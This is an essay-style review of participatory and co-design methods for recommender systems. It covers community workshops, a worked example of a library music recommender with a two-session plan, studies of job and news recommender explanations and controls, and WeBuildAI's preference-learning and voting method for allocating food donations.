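In *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design*, Harrington, Erete and Piper (2019) look back critically on two series of workshops they ran in Chicago. In the first, 13 older Black adults with incomes under $20,000 met five times to discuss health. In the second, 55 people from underserved neighbourhoods attended one of two workshops on city technology. Before the health workshops, some of the researchers volunteered at the residents' centre for months, and the team planned the activities with its staff, but they still ran into serious problems.

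Some residents distrusted the university because they remembered it using Black people in studies while its hospital refused them treatment. Others had taken part in research before and never heard from the researchers again. The team had chosen coloured pencils and markers to make drawing easy, but several of the older adults found them insulting, and one compared the exercise to an activity for fifth graders. People also held back personal stories, and residents worried that complaining about mould in their building might stop them from renewing their leases. In the second series, recordings picked up people telling a neighbour things they would not tell the whole table.

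Brainstorming without constraints also went badly. Harrington and colleagues call it a luxury, because people who are short of money and services find it hard to set those limits aside and want something that will help soon. One idea the older adults mocked up was a petition to the housing authority, which needed no new technology.

These are the researchers' own reflections on work in one city, where they did not compare workshops with another method. Participants in the health series also reported a sense of ownership. But the criticism has persisted, and Lupetti and colleagues still treat fair participation for underserved groups as an unsolved problem in their 2026 review.

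It also conflicts with Chang and Dudy's advice to ignore feasibility. The participants' situations may explain the difference, since the students were imagining a future classroom and the older adults had pressing needs. Musicians who need bookings are probably closer to the older adults. A ranking workshop could start with changes the library can make within a month, then leave time for bolder ideas. When the engineer thinks an idea is impossible, she should write down why and suggest the nearest thing she could build. Chang and Dudy themselves expect feasibility to matter later, when ideas are approximated.

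People in workshops on recommenders may also be afraid to speak openly. A musician who hopes to play at the library may not criticise its system in front of the person who books the concerts. Anonymous written comments would help, as would an hour without staff in the room. Listening histories can be embarrassing or revealing, so nobody should have to show their own.

### Standard activities with a personalised list

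Ekstrand and colleagues list the usual techniques of participatory workshops, including storytelling, mock-ups and low-tech prototypes. All of them can work for ranking with some changes.

In storytelling, participants describe something that happened to them. This works well when a system makes one visible decision about a person, such as refusing a loan. With a ranked list, much of the harm comes from what people never see. Musicians can't tell which listeners missed their songs, and listeners don't know what was left out. The organisers can supply some of this information from records. After a musician has described a quiet month, the engineer can show her (if she agrees) how often her songs were candidates for the list, how often they appeared and at which positions. The cause might turn out to be a rule, a bad photograph or a lack of listeners in her genre.

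A single mock-up of a screen can't represent what every listener would see, and designers tend to fill mock-ups with songs that make them look good. Mock-ups should use real songs from the catalogue and come in several versions, for example for a new listener, a listener with mixed tastes and one who plays the same album every day.

Invented user profiles let a workshop group discuss the same list of recommendations, which their own accounts can't do, and nobody has to reveal what they listen to. A profile might read "plays folk and some jazz, mostly on weekday evenings, last heard a new act in May". Designers who write all the profiles themselves may fill them with stereotypes. It would be safer to combine pieces of several real histories, with permission, and let participants write a few profiles as well.

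A paper list is the obvious low-tech prototype. Participants arrange printed songs in the order they think a given listener should see. Paper makes competition for positions easy to grasp, because nobody can put two songs in first place. But if the pack contains only songs that reached the ranking model, nobody can object to the songs the system removed earlier, so the pack should include some of those, with the reason for removal on the back. Another problem is that people use knowledge the software lacks. For example, someone may move a band up because it was wonderful live last week. Participants should write a reason for each move so that the engineer can say whether the system has any data that corresponds to it.

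Once a rule exists, a group can test it by comparing rankings side by side. The group sees two lists for the same profile, without being told which comes from the current system, and discusses which is better and why. Researchers can also collect many such comparisons and turn them into votes, but in a workshop the reasons are more useful. Organisers will naturally pick profiles for which the two rules disagree, since identical lists give people nothing to discuss. They should then say how common such disagreement is, because a striking example gives the wrong impression if the rules produce the same top ten for 90 of every 100 listeners.

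None of this shows effects across the whole service. To see those, participants need an aggregate view, such as a wall chart with one dot per act, placed by how often listeners would see that act under each rule. Choosing a formal fairness measure is harder, and separate workshops about Kiva have worked on it.

Dataset documentation has to change as well, because what a recommender shows affects the data it collects. A song with no plays may be unpopular, or the system may never have shown it. A card for the play log should record what the system showed as well as what people played. The card will also go out of date quickly. Pushkarna and colleagues observe that software can often answer periscope questions, so the library could refresh those figures every month. Somebody has to revisit the microscope questions in a meeting, because they concern people's reasons.

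### A two-session workshop for a small recommender

The following plan is an untested illustration. The library invites four listeners, two established musicians, three musicians with fewer than 500 plays, a venue owner and two librarians. An engineer and two facilitators, one of them a musician, run two sessions. Each session lasts two and a half hours, so paying the twelve participants $30 an hour costs $1,800 in total.

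| Minutes | Session one | Materials | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Explain what is open, what is fixed and who will decide | The two lists | Corrections to the lists |
| 20 | Discuss whether the library needs a recommender | Alternatives, such as a concert calendar | A decision to go on or stop |
| 30 | Tell stories in pairs about finding music or an audience | Note paper, exposure records for musicians who agree | Written stories, without names if people prefer |
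| 10 | Break | | |
| 45 | Reorder paper lists for two invented listeners | Twelve printed songs per list, three of them songs that the system had removed | Photographs of the lists, with a reason for each move |
| 30 | Group the reasons by the goals behind them | The written reasons | A first map of goals |

In the two weeks before the next session, the engineer turns the reasons into a few possible rules and runs each one on past data. The facilitators send everyone the notes.

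| Minutes | Session two | Materials | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Show what became of each suggestion | A numbered list of remarks | Corrections where the engineer misunderstood |
| 40 | Compare lists side by side | Printed lists for the invented listeners under each rule | Preferences with reasons |
| 10 | Break | | |
| 40 | Examine effects on all 400 acts | Wall chart and card for the play log | Objections and requests for changes |
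| 30 | Revise the goals and choose a rule to try, or none | The map of goals | A proposed rule |
| 15 | Write down the decision | A one-page form | The rule, objections to it and a date for review |

Suppose in the first session a musician with 40 plays turns over one of the removed songs and reads "fewer than 500 plays". She asks, "How do I get to 500 if nobody hears me?" A facilitator writes her question down word for word as remark 14.

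The engineer sees that the remark is about which songs qualify, so changing the ranking weights would not help. Lowering the threshold to 100 plays would not help this musician either. The engineer prepares two alternatives, one reserving one of the ten places in each list for acts below the threshold and the other reserving two. She calculates how often an average act would appear, assuming the library serves 10,000 lists a month.

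| Rule | Each of the 60 acts above the threshold | Each of the 340 acts below it |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | 1,667 times a month | 0 |
| One reserved place | 1,500 | 29 |
| Two reserved places | 1,333 | 59 |

In the second session, the established musicians see that one reserved place would take away a tenth of their appearances, which they can accept. A listener finds a metal song in the folk fan's list and thinks it looks like a mistake, so the group asks for acts in genres that the listener already plays. The venue owner asks where in the list the reserved place would go. With the logarithmic discount, fourth place is worth 0.431 and tenth place 0.289, so the newcomers would get about 50% more exposure in fourth place than in tenth.

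The form then records the decision to reserve the fourth place in each list, for three months, for a randomly chosen act that has fewer than 500 plays and is in a genre the listener listens to. Listeners can turn this off. The form also cites remark 14 as the origin of the rule and notes that two musicians wanted a second reserved place. If the library later drops the rule, the musician who made the remark can find out and ask why.

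### When participants want different things

The group in this example agreed fairly easily. In a real workshop, an established musician might say that proven songs should always come first because listeners will leave otherwise, and a newcomer might reply that this keeps the same 60 acts on top forever. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy of goals, a method from a 2013 paper by Rau and colleagues, may help resolve such conflicts.

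A facilitator can build a hierarchy of goals by asking each person why they want what they want. The established musician wants high positions to keep an audience, and the newcomer wants a reserved place to find one. Both could agree that the service exists to help local musicians find listeners who come back. The next level has two goals, that listeners trust the list and that every act gets a first hearing. Reserved places, genre matching and play thresholds go at the bottom because they are means, which the group can change without giving up a goal.

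The hierarchy also helps if the group decides in advance which goal to compromise on, and by how much. It might agree that listeners' trust comes first, and that the library will measure it by how often they skip the song in fourth place. If skips rise by more than 20%, the library moves the reserved place down to seventh. The group reconsiders having a reserved place only if that fails. Both musicians have seen these steps, so they can follow them instead of arguing about whose interests matter more.

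Ekstrand and colleagues add that the hierarchy must come from the participants. If an engineer arrives with "listener satisfaction" already at the top, the participants don't get to decide which goal matters most. Vague goals are another risk, because everybody can agree that a list should be "fair" and mean something different by it. The group can check for this by describing a list that would violate each goal. If the musicians can't agree on an example, they have not agreed on the goal. Some conflicts will also be between the top-level goals themselves, for instance if the library's funders mainly want large audience figures, and then a hierarchy can only make the disagreement clear.

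### Putting technical choices to the public

Twelve people can discuss a rule in depth, but they can't represent every listener. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (2025), Simson, Draxler and colleagues tried to reach many more people through a music-themed citizen science website. Visitors first played a game in which they guessed whether AI had made a piece of music, then gave advice on a hypothetical system that predicts whether people on low incomes in the United States have public health insurance.

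The 517 participants answered up to eight questions about how to build and evaluate the system. One was about which racial groups the training data should include, and another was about whether the model could use race and sex. The four questions about building the model allowed 16,352 combinations of answers. Each question came with a short explanation of the trade-off behind it, and participants could decline to answer, suggest another option or say that they did not understand.

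For every question, fewer than 10% of people said they did not understand, though many skipped questions. About half wanted to keep every racial group in the data. The most popular way of evaluating the system also avoided lumping all minorities together, a common shortcut in published research. Simson and colleagues then built all 16,352 models and found that the most popular one came close to the best available trade-offs between predictive performance and fairness.

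Other answers were less reassuring. The second most popular choice of training data was data from white people only, and Simson and colleagues suspect that the wording of their introduction contributed to this. Participants split almost evenly between two definitions of fairness, which gives a developer little guidance. One definition compares how many of the insured people in each group the system correctly identifies, and the other compares how often its predictions of insurance are right for each group.

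The study shows that members of the public will give usable answers to some technical questions, at least when nothing is at stake. It did not test how well they understood the questions, and visitors to a music website are not a representative sample. Simson and colleagues recommend running a pilot to catch confusing questions and committing in advance to how the answers will count. They also suggest letting the public rule out options, so that developers choose only among those that remain.

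The library could do this with its own settings. Three play thresholds, three options for reserved places (none, one or two) and four weights for past plays make 36 possible rules. If the public requires at least one reserved place, 24 are left. The questions would need example lists and a chart of effects beside each option, since few people know what a weight of 0.3 would do to the songs they see. The library should also count musicians' answers separately, because listeners would far outnumber them and could rule out reserved places altogether.

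## What readers, job seekers and artists ask to change

Researchers have asked job seekers, news readers, journalists and young people what they would change about recommenders. Most of these studies are interviews, focus groups or short workshops, and in many, participants commented on something researchers had already made. Participants had the most influence over explanations and controls. They also complained about which items the systems favour, but rarely got to decide that.

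### Explaining a job match

Job recommenders serve at least three groups: candidates, companies with vacancies, and recruiters. For *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) interviewed two people from each group for about an hour each. Every participant saw a graph, a short text and a bar chart, each explaining a recommended match. The graph showed the links between candidate and vacancy, such as a previous job in the same line of work, and the weight the model gave each link. ChatGPT had written the text from the graph, and the bar chart showed the same weights. The interviewers checked what people had understood, then asked what they would add or remove.

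| Group | Preferred explanation | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Short text | Salary, travel distance and minimum requirements at the top, and a reason why other vacancies lost out |
| Recruiters | Text, with a longer version available | Deal-breakers first, arguments to use with both sides, and the CV and vacancy at hand for checking |
| Company representatives | Simplified graph | Details only on request, and an overview of alternative candidates |

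All three groups disliked the bar chart but suggested ways to improve it. One candidate wanted it to show that experience with Excel counted towards the match and the ability to drive a truck did not. The two recruiters disagreed about length. One wanted plenty to talk about on the phone, and the other wanted three short paragraphs.

The paper calls this co-design, and the participants did reshape the explanations. On the scale that Ekstrand and colleagues use, it is involvement, because the researchers had chosen the formats and hand-picked examples that looked sensible. With two people per group, it's also hard to tell a group's preference from a personal one. The candidates' question about other vacancies went beyond the explanations to the ranking, which was not open to change. They had noticed paths in the graph running through jobs that seemed closer to them, and wondered why the system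 had not recommended those.

### A test with shuffled explanations

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024), in *Creating Healthy Friction*, built a prototype with all three formats and tested it on 30 people, ten from each group. Participants played the part of a candidate, company or recruiter and picked the best of five recommendations. They did this twice, in random order, once with the model's real explanations and once with explanations that used the same data but shuffled how much each link mattered.

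| Average result | Shuffled | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice (0–3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time taken (seconds) | 366 | 330 |
| Transparency (1–10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness (1–10) | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust (1–10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |

None of these differences was statistically significant in any group. Only seven people changed their choice between rounds. Participants often named a candidate's work experience as the model's main reason, even when the shuffled explanation gave it below-average importance. In the text version, the two rounds differed mainly in phrases like "somewhat important" and "very important", which people overlooked. Candidates and recruiters liked the text format best, but it gave them a poor understanding of what the model had weighed.

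The test made any benefit from the explanations hard to detect. Both rounds used the same five options, so many people had already made up their minds, and ten people per group can reveal only large effects. The "correct" choice came from records on a Chinese job site, which may not show the best match. Even so, the result is a warning for co-design, since people can ask for an explanation, get it, rate it well and learn little from it. A team could check for this by including a shuffled version in its own trials.

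Schellingerhout and colleagues concluded that explanations should support people's own judgment instead of trying to persuade them. *OKRA* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2025) describes their next model, which can produce separate explanations for candidates and companies, with arguments for and against a match. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) left evaluating those explanations to later work.

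OKRA also contains a choice that matters more to candidates than the format of an explanation. It scores each match once from the candidate's side and once from the company's, then ranks by the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{match} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

If a job scores 90 for the candidate and 10 for the company, the combined score is 18, whereas an ordinary average would be 50. Schellingerhout and colleagues chose this formula because they see little use in recommending a job that someone wants but is unlikely to get. Someone trying to change careers might still want to see such jobs. All the models they tested also treated rural candidates and companies somewhat worse than urban ones, a difference nobody could have noticed from the explanation of a single match.

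Other projects involve only one side. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya, 2025) consulted four job seekers while designing a system that explains hiring decisions, then interviewed 20 about the prototype. The project avoided conflicts between job seekers, recruiters and companies because only job seekers took part.

### One match, three readers

Suppose a system recommends a bookkeeping job to a candidate who lives 55 minutes away. She and the recruiter both want the commute near the top of the explanation. Beyond that, she wants a few lines that help her find reasons to decline, while the recruiter wants enough material to persuade her and the company to agree. A single text would probably be too long for her and not detailed enough for the recruiter, and it might read like a sales pitch when she wants to check whether the job suits her.

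The simplest solution is to give each group a separate view. This best fits the preferences expressed in the interviews, though Schellingerhout and colleagues note that it makes the system more complex. It also prevents candidates from seeing what the other groups read about them. In the prototype, explanations sometimes drew on stored data that was missing from the CV, which confused participants. A real candidate would want to know if such data were wrong.

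With a shared view, everyone reads the same explanation and anyone can point out a mistake. Schellingerhout and colleagues cite some support for covering both sides: in research on online dating, two-sided explanations worked better than one-sided ones when a choice had significant downsides. But a shared view could also reveal confidential facts to the company, such as the lowest salary a candidate has told the recruiter she would accept.

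The groups could also negotiate a rule about who sees which facts, and leave the format to each reader. It might look like this:

| Fact | Candidate | Recruiter | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met and missed | Always | Always | Always |
| Commute and salary | At the top | At the top | On request |
| Stored data about the candidate | Always, with a way to correct it | Always | Only what is in the CV |
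| Lowest acceptable salary | Always | With her consent | Never |
| Strongest argument against the match | Always | Always | Always |

The recruiter might resist the last row because it makes the match harder to sell, and the candidate might insist on it for the same reason. If separate views have no such rule, the operator decides what each side learns, so the negotiated version seems better wherever the readers are bargaining with one another. It takes more work because the groups have to meet. Schellingerhout and colleagues interviewed their participants individually, which revealed the differences but gave participants no chance to settle them.

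### What news readers want to control

For *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, Harambam, Bountouridis and colleagues (2019) held four focus groups with 21 Dutch news readers. They demonstrated a mock news site on a big screen, with editors' headlines on the left and nine personalised recommendations on the right. They used placeholder text instead of real articles so that participants would concentrate on the controls.

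| Where the control acts | What the prototype offered | How readers reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A summary of past reading, with sliders for politics, sports and entertainment | They liked seeing their history but found the three topics too broad |
| Process | A choice of six ranking methods | They were enthusiastic, with many questions about how each method worked |
| Output | Sliders that reorder the finished list | They liked this least, and several felt it gave them no real control |

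Readers wanted to know whether the site tracked people who had not registered and whether it used information from Facebook. Several wanted to see their reading history so they could learn from it, for instance by noticing that they read too much gossip. They were unsure whether turning down the politics slider would erase the system's record of their years of reading about politics. One suggested that the sliders start at the reader's current mix and be adjusted from there.

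One reader said opening a menu every time would be "one click too far", and another wanted the settings inside the recommendation box. Some readers preferred excluding a few topics to building a list of interests. Others doubted they needed recommendations at all, since a news site already has sections to scroll through.

Three of the six ranking methods had the names and descriptions of characters. The Explorer was described as offering unexplored territory, the Diplomat as offering news from the other ideological side, and the Wizard as offering surprises. One reader hoped the Wizard would use their interest in politics to find an excellent review of a political film, but in the prototype it put articles in random order. Another asked how the Diplomat knew anyone's political leaning. The Diplomat alternated between articles popular with similar readers and articles popular with dissimilar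 ones, without determining anyone's political leaning. People were judging the descriptions, which overstated what the ranking rules did. When controls are co-designed, somebody needs to run each rule on real articles and ask readers whether the name still fits.

This was consultation, because the readers gave opinions on controls that researchers had designed. One participant suspected that such controls would create only an illusion of influence over a business built on personal data. In *‘Transparency is Meant for Control’ and Vice Versa*, Storms, Alvarado and Monteiro-Krebs (2022) gave participants a larger role. They ran two workshops in which participants came up with interface features themselves, followed by an evaluation of mock-ups. They found that people are frustrated when they get information but no control, and are unsure what their changes do when controls come without information.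 This level of participation was involvement, though the task was limited to the interface.

Van den Bogaert, Geerts and Harambam (2024) followed up on these characters in *Putting a Human Face on the Algorithm*, working with 27 Dutch and Belgian readers to develop new ones and then evaluate the most promising. They ended up with an Expert, a Challenger and an Unwinder, each matching a common reason for reading news. This again looks like involvement, since the readers' motives shaped the options but the researchers had already chosen characters as the solution. SIDN Fund's *Recommendation avatars give news algorithms a face* describes how visitors to a news site would pick an avatar that stands for a particular configuration of the algorithm.

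Engineers who want to build what users ask for get little help from research. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) is by the team that built POPROX, a live platform for news recommendation experiments. The team soon saw a need for topic settings, because some people want sports every day and others never do. Commercial news services commonly offer these settings, but the team could not find any news recommendation papers that used readers' declared interests. Few standard offline metrics measure whether a system follows those interests. The team also saw a risk that readers with more control would miss informative articles that an editor would want them to see.

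People may not use the controls they ask for. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), most users leave recommender controls alone. One proposed remedy is to highlight which items a change would add to or remove from the feed. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group could view and edit the system's description of their news preferences. The researchers paid participants and periodically showed them the description, so the results can show what happens when people see their profile, but not whether they would look for it unprompted.

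### Journalists and musicians on what deserves a place

Providers care more about which items the system favours than about settings on a reader's screen. For *It's just a robot that looks at numbers* (2023), Alaqabawy, Satwani and colleagues interviewed nine journalists from publications in Colorado and Texas for about an hour each. Several said recommenders reward outrage and popularity over careful reporting. One objected that readers take "top stories" to mean the most important ones. When a well-reported story did badly, some newsrooms rewrote the headline or sent notifications at different times, without knowing whether either would help. Another journalist said the algorithms made reporting itself harder because they changed how people on the ground saw journalists.

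The journalists wanted editors involved in selecting news, more space for local news and original reporting, and information about how the systems treat their work. They disagreed about personalisation, which some would avoid altogether. Their descriptions of how the platforms rank news are outsiders' beliefs, so the interviews are better evidence of what journalists value than of how the algorithms work.

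This was consultation, and turning the requests into rules would raise new problems. If stories labelled "original reporting" were ranked higher, every journalist competing for the same readers would have a reason to apply the label loosely. Alaqabawy and colleagues list this among the questions they hope to study, using POPROX to test possible answers.

Working for the organisation that owns a recommender doesn't guarantee influence over its design. *Balancing Needs and Values*, based on workshops and interviews with journalists, editors and technical staff at a Dutch news platform, describes a tendency to prioritise technical aims that suit immediate business goals. *Bridging the Tech Editorial Gap* found that steering groups and employees who understood both editorial and technical work helped at two Scandinavian news organisations, but journalists and data scientists still lacked sustained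 collaboration. In *Journalists as Design Partners for AI*, Gutierrez-Lopez, Missaoui and colleagues describe a project that gave journalists a larger role, designing a tool for researching and verifying news with AI experts. Co-design is probably easier there, because journalists would use the tool themselves and it doesn't divide readers' attention among them.

Ekstrand and colleagues point to research by Ferraro and colleagues (2021) on what music artists want from recommendation. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) addresses fair treatment in design with a matrix of what artists, labels and listeners might want from an independent streaming platform. Artists might want to have the same chance of being recommended regardless of popularity, reach listeners likely to enjoy their work, and earn a living from it. Labels might want all their artists to appear, and listeners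 might want varied music that suits their tastes, at a lower cost.

These wishes collide quickly. If the city library shared its 100,000 monthly places equally among all 400 acts, each would appear 250 times. The 60 established acts would lose 85% of their current 1,667 appearances, and folk fans would find a lot of metal in their lists. "The same chance" could instead mean an equal chance among listeners who already play the genre, in which case an act in an unpopular genre would still appear less often. Musicians might reasonably prefer either reading. A design team can fill in such a matrix without a single musician present, so it works better as a list of questions for artists than as a record of their answers. (Workshops in which providers write the fairness measures themselves are a further step.)

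### Young people and the purpose of a feed

Recent co-design studies of social media have returned to the question of what a feed is for. *Social Media Should Feel Like Minecraft, Not Instagram* (2025) argues that the term "social media" leads young people to think of Instagram and TikTok, and of the debates about addiction and mental health around them. The researchers therefore held co-design interviews around a fictional scenario, free of real-world constraints, and asked what kinds of connection young people would want there. Like Chang and Dudy's imagined classrooms, this method lets participants help define the problem before anyone proposes a ranking. It leaves others to work out what a feed that feels like Minecraft would rank first.

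*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) deals more directly with the ranked list. Young adults acted as the designer of a recommendation algorithm for an invented person. They chose values for that person, assembled a news feed to match and compared it with a feed built to maximise engagement. The researchers used an invented person to draw out views on how a feed should work in general, rather than what each participant enjoys. This is involvement, since participants decided on content and priority within an exercise that the researchers had set.

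In two-hour workshops for *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), participants listed how algorithmic feeds affected their mental well-being, then designed an ideal platform. The researchers deliberately gave no input on the designs, so nobody steered the participants or warned them about side effects. Tools such as *Bonsai* (2025), which creates a feed from a plain-language description, let people try out an idea, but only on their own feed.

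Young people's ideas have also gone into a working platform. *Designing Youth Social Media through Problem Space Attunement* (2026) summarises a doctoral project in which young people helped to set design goals, evaluation criteria and limits on what the platform should do. This nearly counts as participation, although the researcher still turned their views into design directions. In early results from a field trial, participants posted about twice as often as on a control version, despite receiving fewer reactions. They also said they felt more motivated to share and more curious about what others posted. These reports suggest, more strongly than the extra posts do, that the platform gave young people what they had asked for. The trial compared whole platforms, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the feed.

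## Turning people's judgments into a ranking rule

The people in those studies could say which items deserved to rank higher, but someone else decided whether to change the ranking. To give participants that decision, a project has to turn their judgments into a rule that software can apply to cases nobody has discussed. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, developed a method for this and spent a year trying it with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh.

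Shops and caterers call the charity when they have surplus food. A dispatcher on its staff picks a nonprofit organisation for the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days each dispatcher handled over 100 donations and often chose whichever organisation came to mind, so 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would recommend recipients for each donation. Like musicians in a catalogue, the recipients compete for places on a list. Helping one group can also burden another, since the organisation in greatest need may be a long drive for the volunteer.

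### Choosing what the rule can consider

The software can weigh only facts it has data on, which engineers call features. Lee and colleagues took their features from earlier interviews with 31 people, including staff, donors, volunteers, pantry workers and pantry clients (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*). They kept the eight features that interviewees mentioned most often and that had reliable data.

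| What the features describe | 412 Food Rescue | Rough equivalent for the library's songs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the match | Travel time | Distance from what the listener usually plays |
| Need | Poverty rate, income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood; number of clients | Total plays so far |
| Past allocation | Weeks since the last donation; donations in the past three months | Times recommended in the past month |
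| The item | Common food (such as bread) or uncommon (such as meat) | New release or older song |

The features for past allocation are worth copying, because a rule that scores each song only by how well it suits one listener can keep picking the same acts. If the rule includes each act's recent appearances as a feature, participants can say how far an act that has rarely appeared should move up.

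The eight features left out some of what people said in the interviews. Three of the recipient organisations declined to rank signs of need, and one of them said, "I don't know whose hunger is more important to address". Another remembered the charity's manager offering mangoes because the pantry served many refugees from Southeast Asia, a consideration none of the features would capture. One pantry client suggested that people vote on which factors should count, but clients got no such vote and did not help build the rule. The charity had no contact details for them, so pantry staff took part as their proxies.

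### Learning priorities from comparisons

Three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors took part. In the first session, which lasted an hour, each participant read descriptions of 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which recipient in each pair should get the donation.

Lee and colleagues then fitted a random utility model to each person's answers. A model of this kind assumes that each option has a typical value to the person, plus some random variation, since nobody answers with perfect consistency. For person $i$ and option $x$, the typical value (the paper calls it the mode utility) is

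$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x$$

Here $x$ lists the option's features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and $\beta_i$ lists the weights the person gives them. This is a weighted sum, like the score in X's feed. "Value" means benefit to society as that person sees it, not personal gain.

The random variation follows a bell curve. Procaccia (2026), a co-author who teaches the method at Harvard, scales it so that the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is $\Phi(\mu_i(x) - \mu_i(y))$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Take an invented volunteer with three weights:

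| Feature | Weight | Pantry x | Pantry y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Travel time | −1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weeks since last donation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Typical value | | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The difference is 0.4, and $\Phi(0.4)$ is about 0.66, so the model predicts that she would choose pantry x about two times in three. To fit the model, the computer works in the other direction, starting from her choices and adjusting the weights until those choices are as likely as possible.

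The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and other more flexible models, but these weighted sums predicted best, probably because each person had given at most about 150 answers. However, a single weight on size can't represent the preferences of several participants, who favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones.

Random questions also waste some of people's time, because many have obvious answers. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes an online platform that tests whether carefully chosen questions work better, using the problem of which COVID-19 patients should get priority.

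### Writing the rule by hand

In a second session, participants could write their own rule by giving points to each feature, then try it on a few comparisons and adjust it. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned model. Finally, 15 people saw both of their models as unlabelled graphs, along with the cases where the two disagreed, and picked one. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model over the rule they had written.

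Fourteen of them had also answered 50 new comparisons as a test. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of these answers and the handwritten rules predicted 78%, while guessing would get 50%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% for one volunteer to 94% for one food pantry. This test somewhat favours the learned models, because many people had trained their model last, so it reflected their latest thinking.

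The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his handwritten rule over the learned model, even though the rule predicted 76% of his answers and the model 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. A staff member found that comparisons made her think about daily operations, so she gave the most weight to travel time. Her written rule favoured poor areas instead, and she chose the learned model because she thought it was more realistic. One volunteer didn't notice that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones until he wrote a rule. He then decided that size shouldn't matter.

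Neither method, then, is a neutral record of what people already believe, but using both at least lets people catch their own contradictions. The library could ask participants to compare songs for an invented listener in the same way. It would also need to ask about whole lists, because ten songs that each win their comparison may all sound alike.

### Combining the votes

When a donation arrives, the software ranks all eligible recipients once with each person's model and treats each ranking as that person's vote. It combines the votes using the Borda rule. With $m$ recipients, each voter gives $m - k$ points to the recipient in place $k$, so with three recipients the first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. The recipient with the most points overall comes first.

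All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Suppose staff rank three organisations a, c, b and everyone else ranks them b, a, c.

| | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46 votes) | 92 | 0 | 46 |
| Everyone else (54 votes) | 54 | 108 | 0 |
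| Total | 146 | 108 | 46 |

Organisation a beats b by 146 to 108. If each of the four groups had 25 votes, b would win by 150 to 125.

Organisation c can't win either way, but its presence on the list affects who wins. If only a and b were listed, b would win by 54 votes to 46 under the participants' weights. In a music catalogue, c could be a near-copy of song a, uploaded to raise a's rank. Letting each act enter only one song per vote would stop the simplest version of this trick.

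### Who should set the weights

Of the 15 participants whose views Lee and colleagues counted, 13 gave staff the most weight, because staff run the service and see all of it. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last, so people evidently did not just favour their own group. But the three staff members shared 46 votes, about 15 each, which was five times as many as each of the eight recipient organisations had. The average that set these weights also included the staff's own opinions but not those of food pantry clients.

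I would not expect such restraint from musicians whose income depends on the outcome. If established acts and newcomers want opposite rules, choosing the weights largely decides which rule wins. Lee and colleagues also argue that nobody can gain by giving false answers, because each person's model affects many decisions they can't foresee. That seems plausible for food deliveries but less so for music, because an act with 5,000 plays gains from any rule that rewards past plays, whoever is listening.

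The library could start by giving each group the same number of votes, ask for reasons before changing that, and settle the numbers before anyone sees which acts they help. It could then rerun the vote with other plausible weights. If the winner changes, as in the example above, the participants have more to discuss. A commercial platform should not get 46% of the votes by default, since it wants engagement and sales and already controls the code.

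Even with good weights, participants in a process like this share only part of the design authority. The researchers still chose the final features, the type of model and the voting rule. On the scale that Ekstrand and colleagues use, this process counts as involvement, though it lets participants influence the objective function, which few participatory projects do.

### Showing people their influence

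The software shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. For each one, the screen highlights the features on which it ranks in the top 10%. It also shows the organisation's Borda score next to the highest possible score, and the average rank each group gave the organisation.

Seven participants also wanted to see each group's first choice, because the top twelve often contained none of these first choices. Borda favours options that many voters rank fairly high, which is sensible for sharing out bread. For music, it could fill everyone's list with inoffensive songs that nobody loves. A recommender could avoid this by using the vote only for shared questions, such as how much help newcomers should get, and using personalised predictions for taste.

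In interviews, all participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave poverty and food access less weight than she did. Staff members discovered that they disagreed about the size of recipients, and that volunteers minded long drives less than they had assumed. The people who reported more trust had worked with the researchers for months, so their answers are weak evidence of how a stranger would see the algorithm.

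### A test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished rule, with all 23 models, on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. They compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| | Participants' rule | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 42 | 68 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | About 20% | About 5% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 20 | 59 |
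| Median poverty rate where the food went | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Median distance | 5.5 miles | 6.15 miles |

The Gini index is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. The participants' rule spread the food much more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, with slightly shorter trips.

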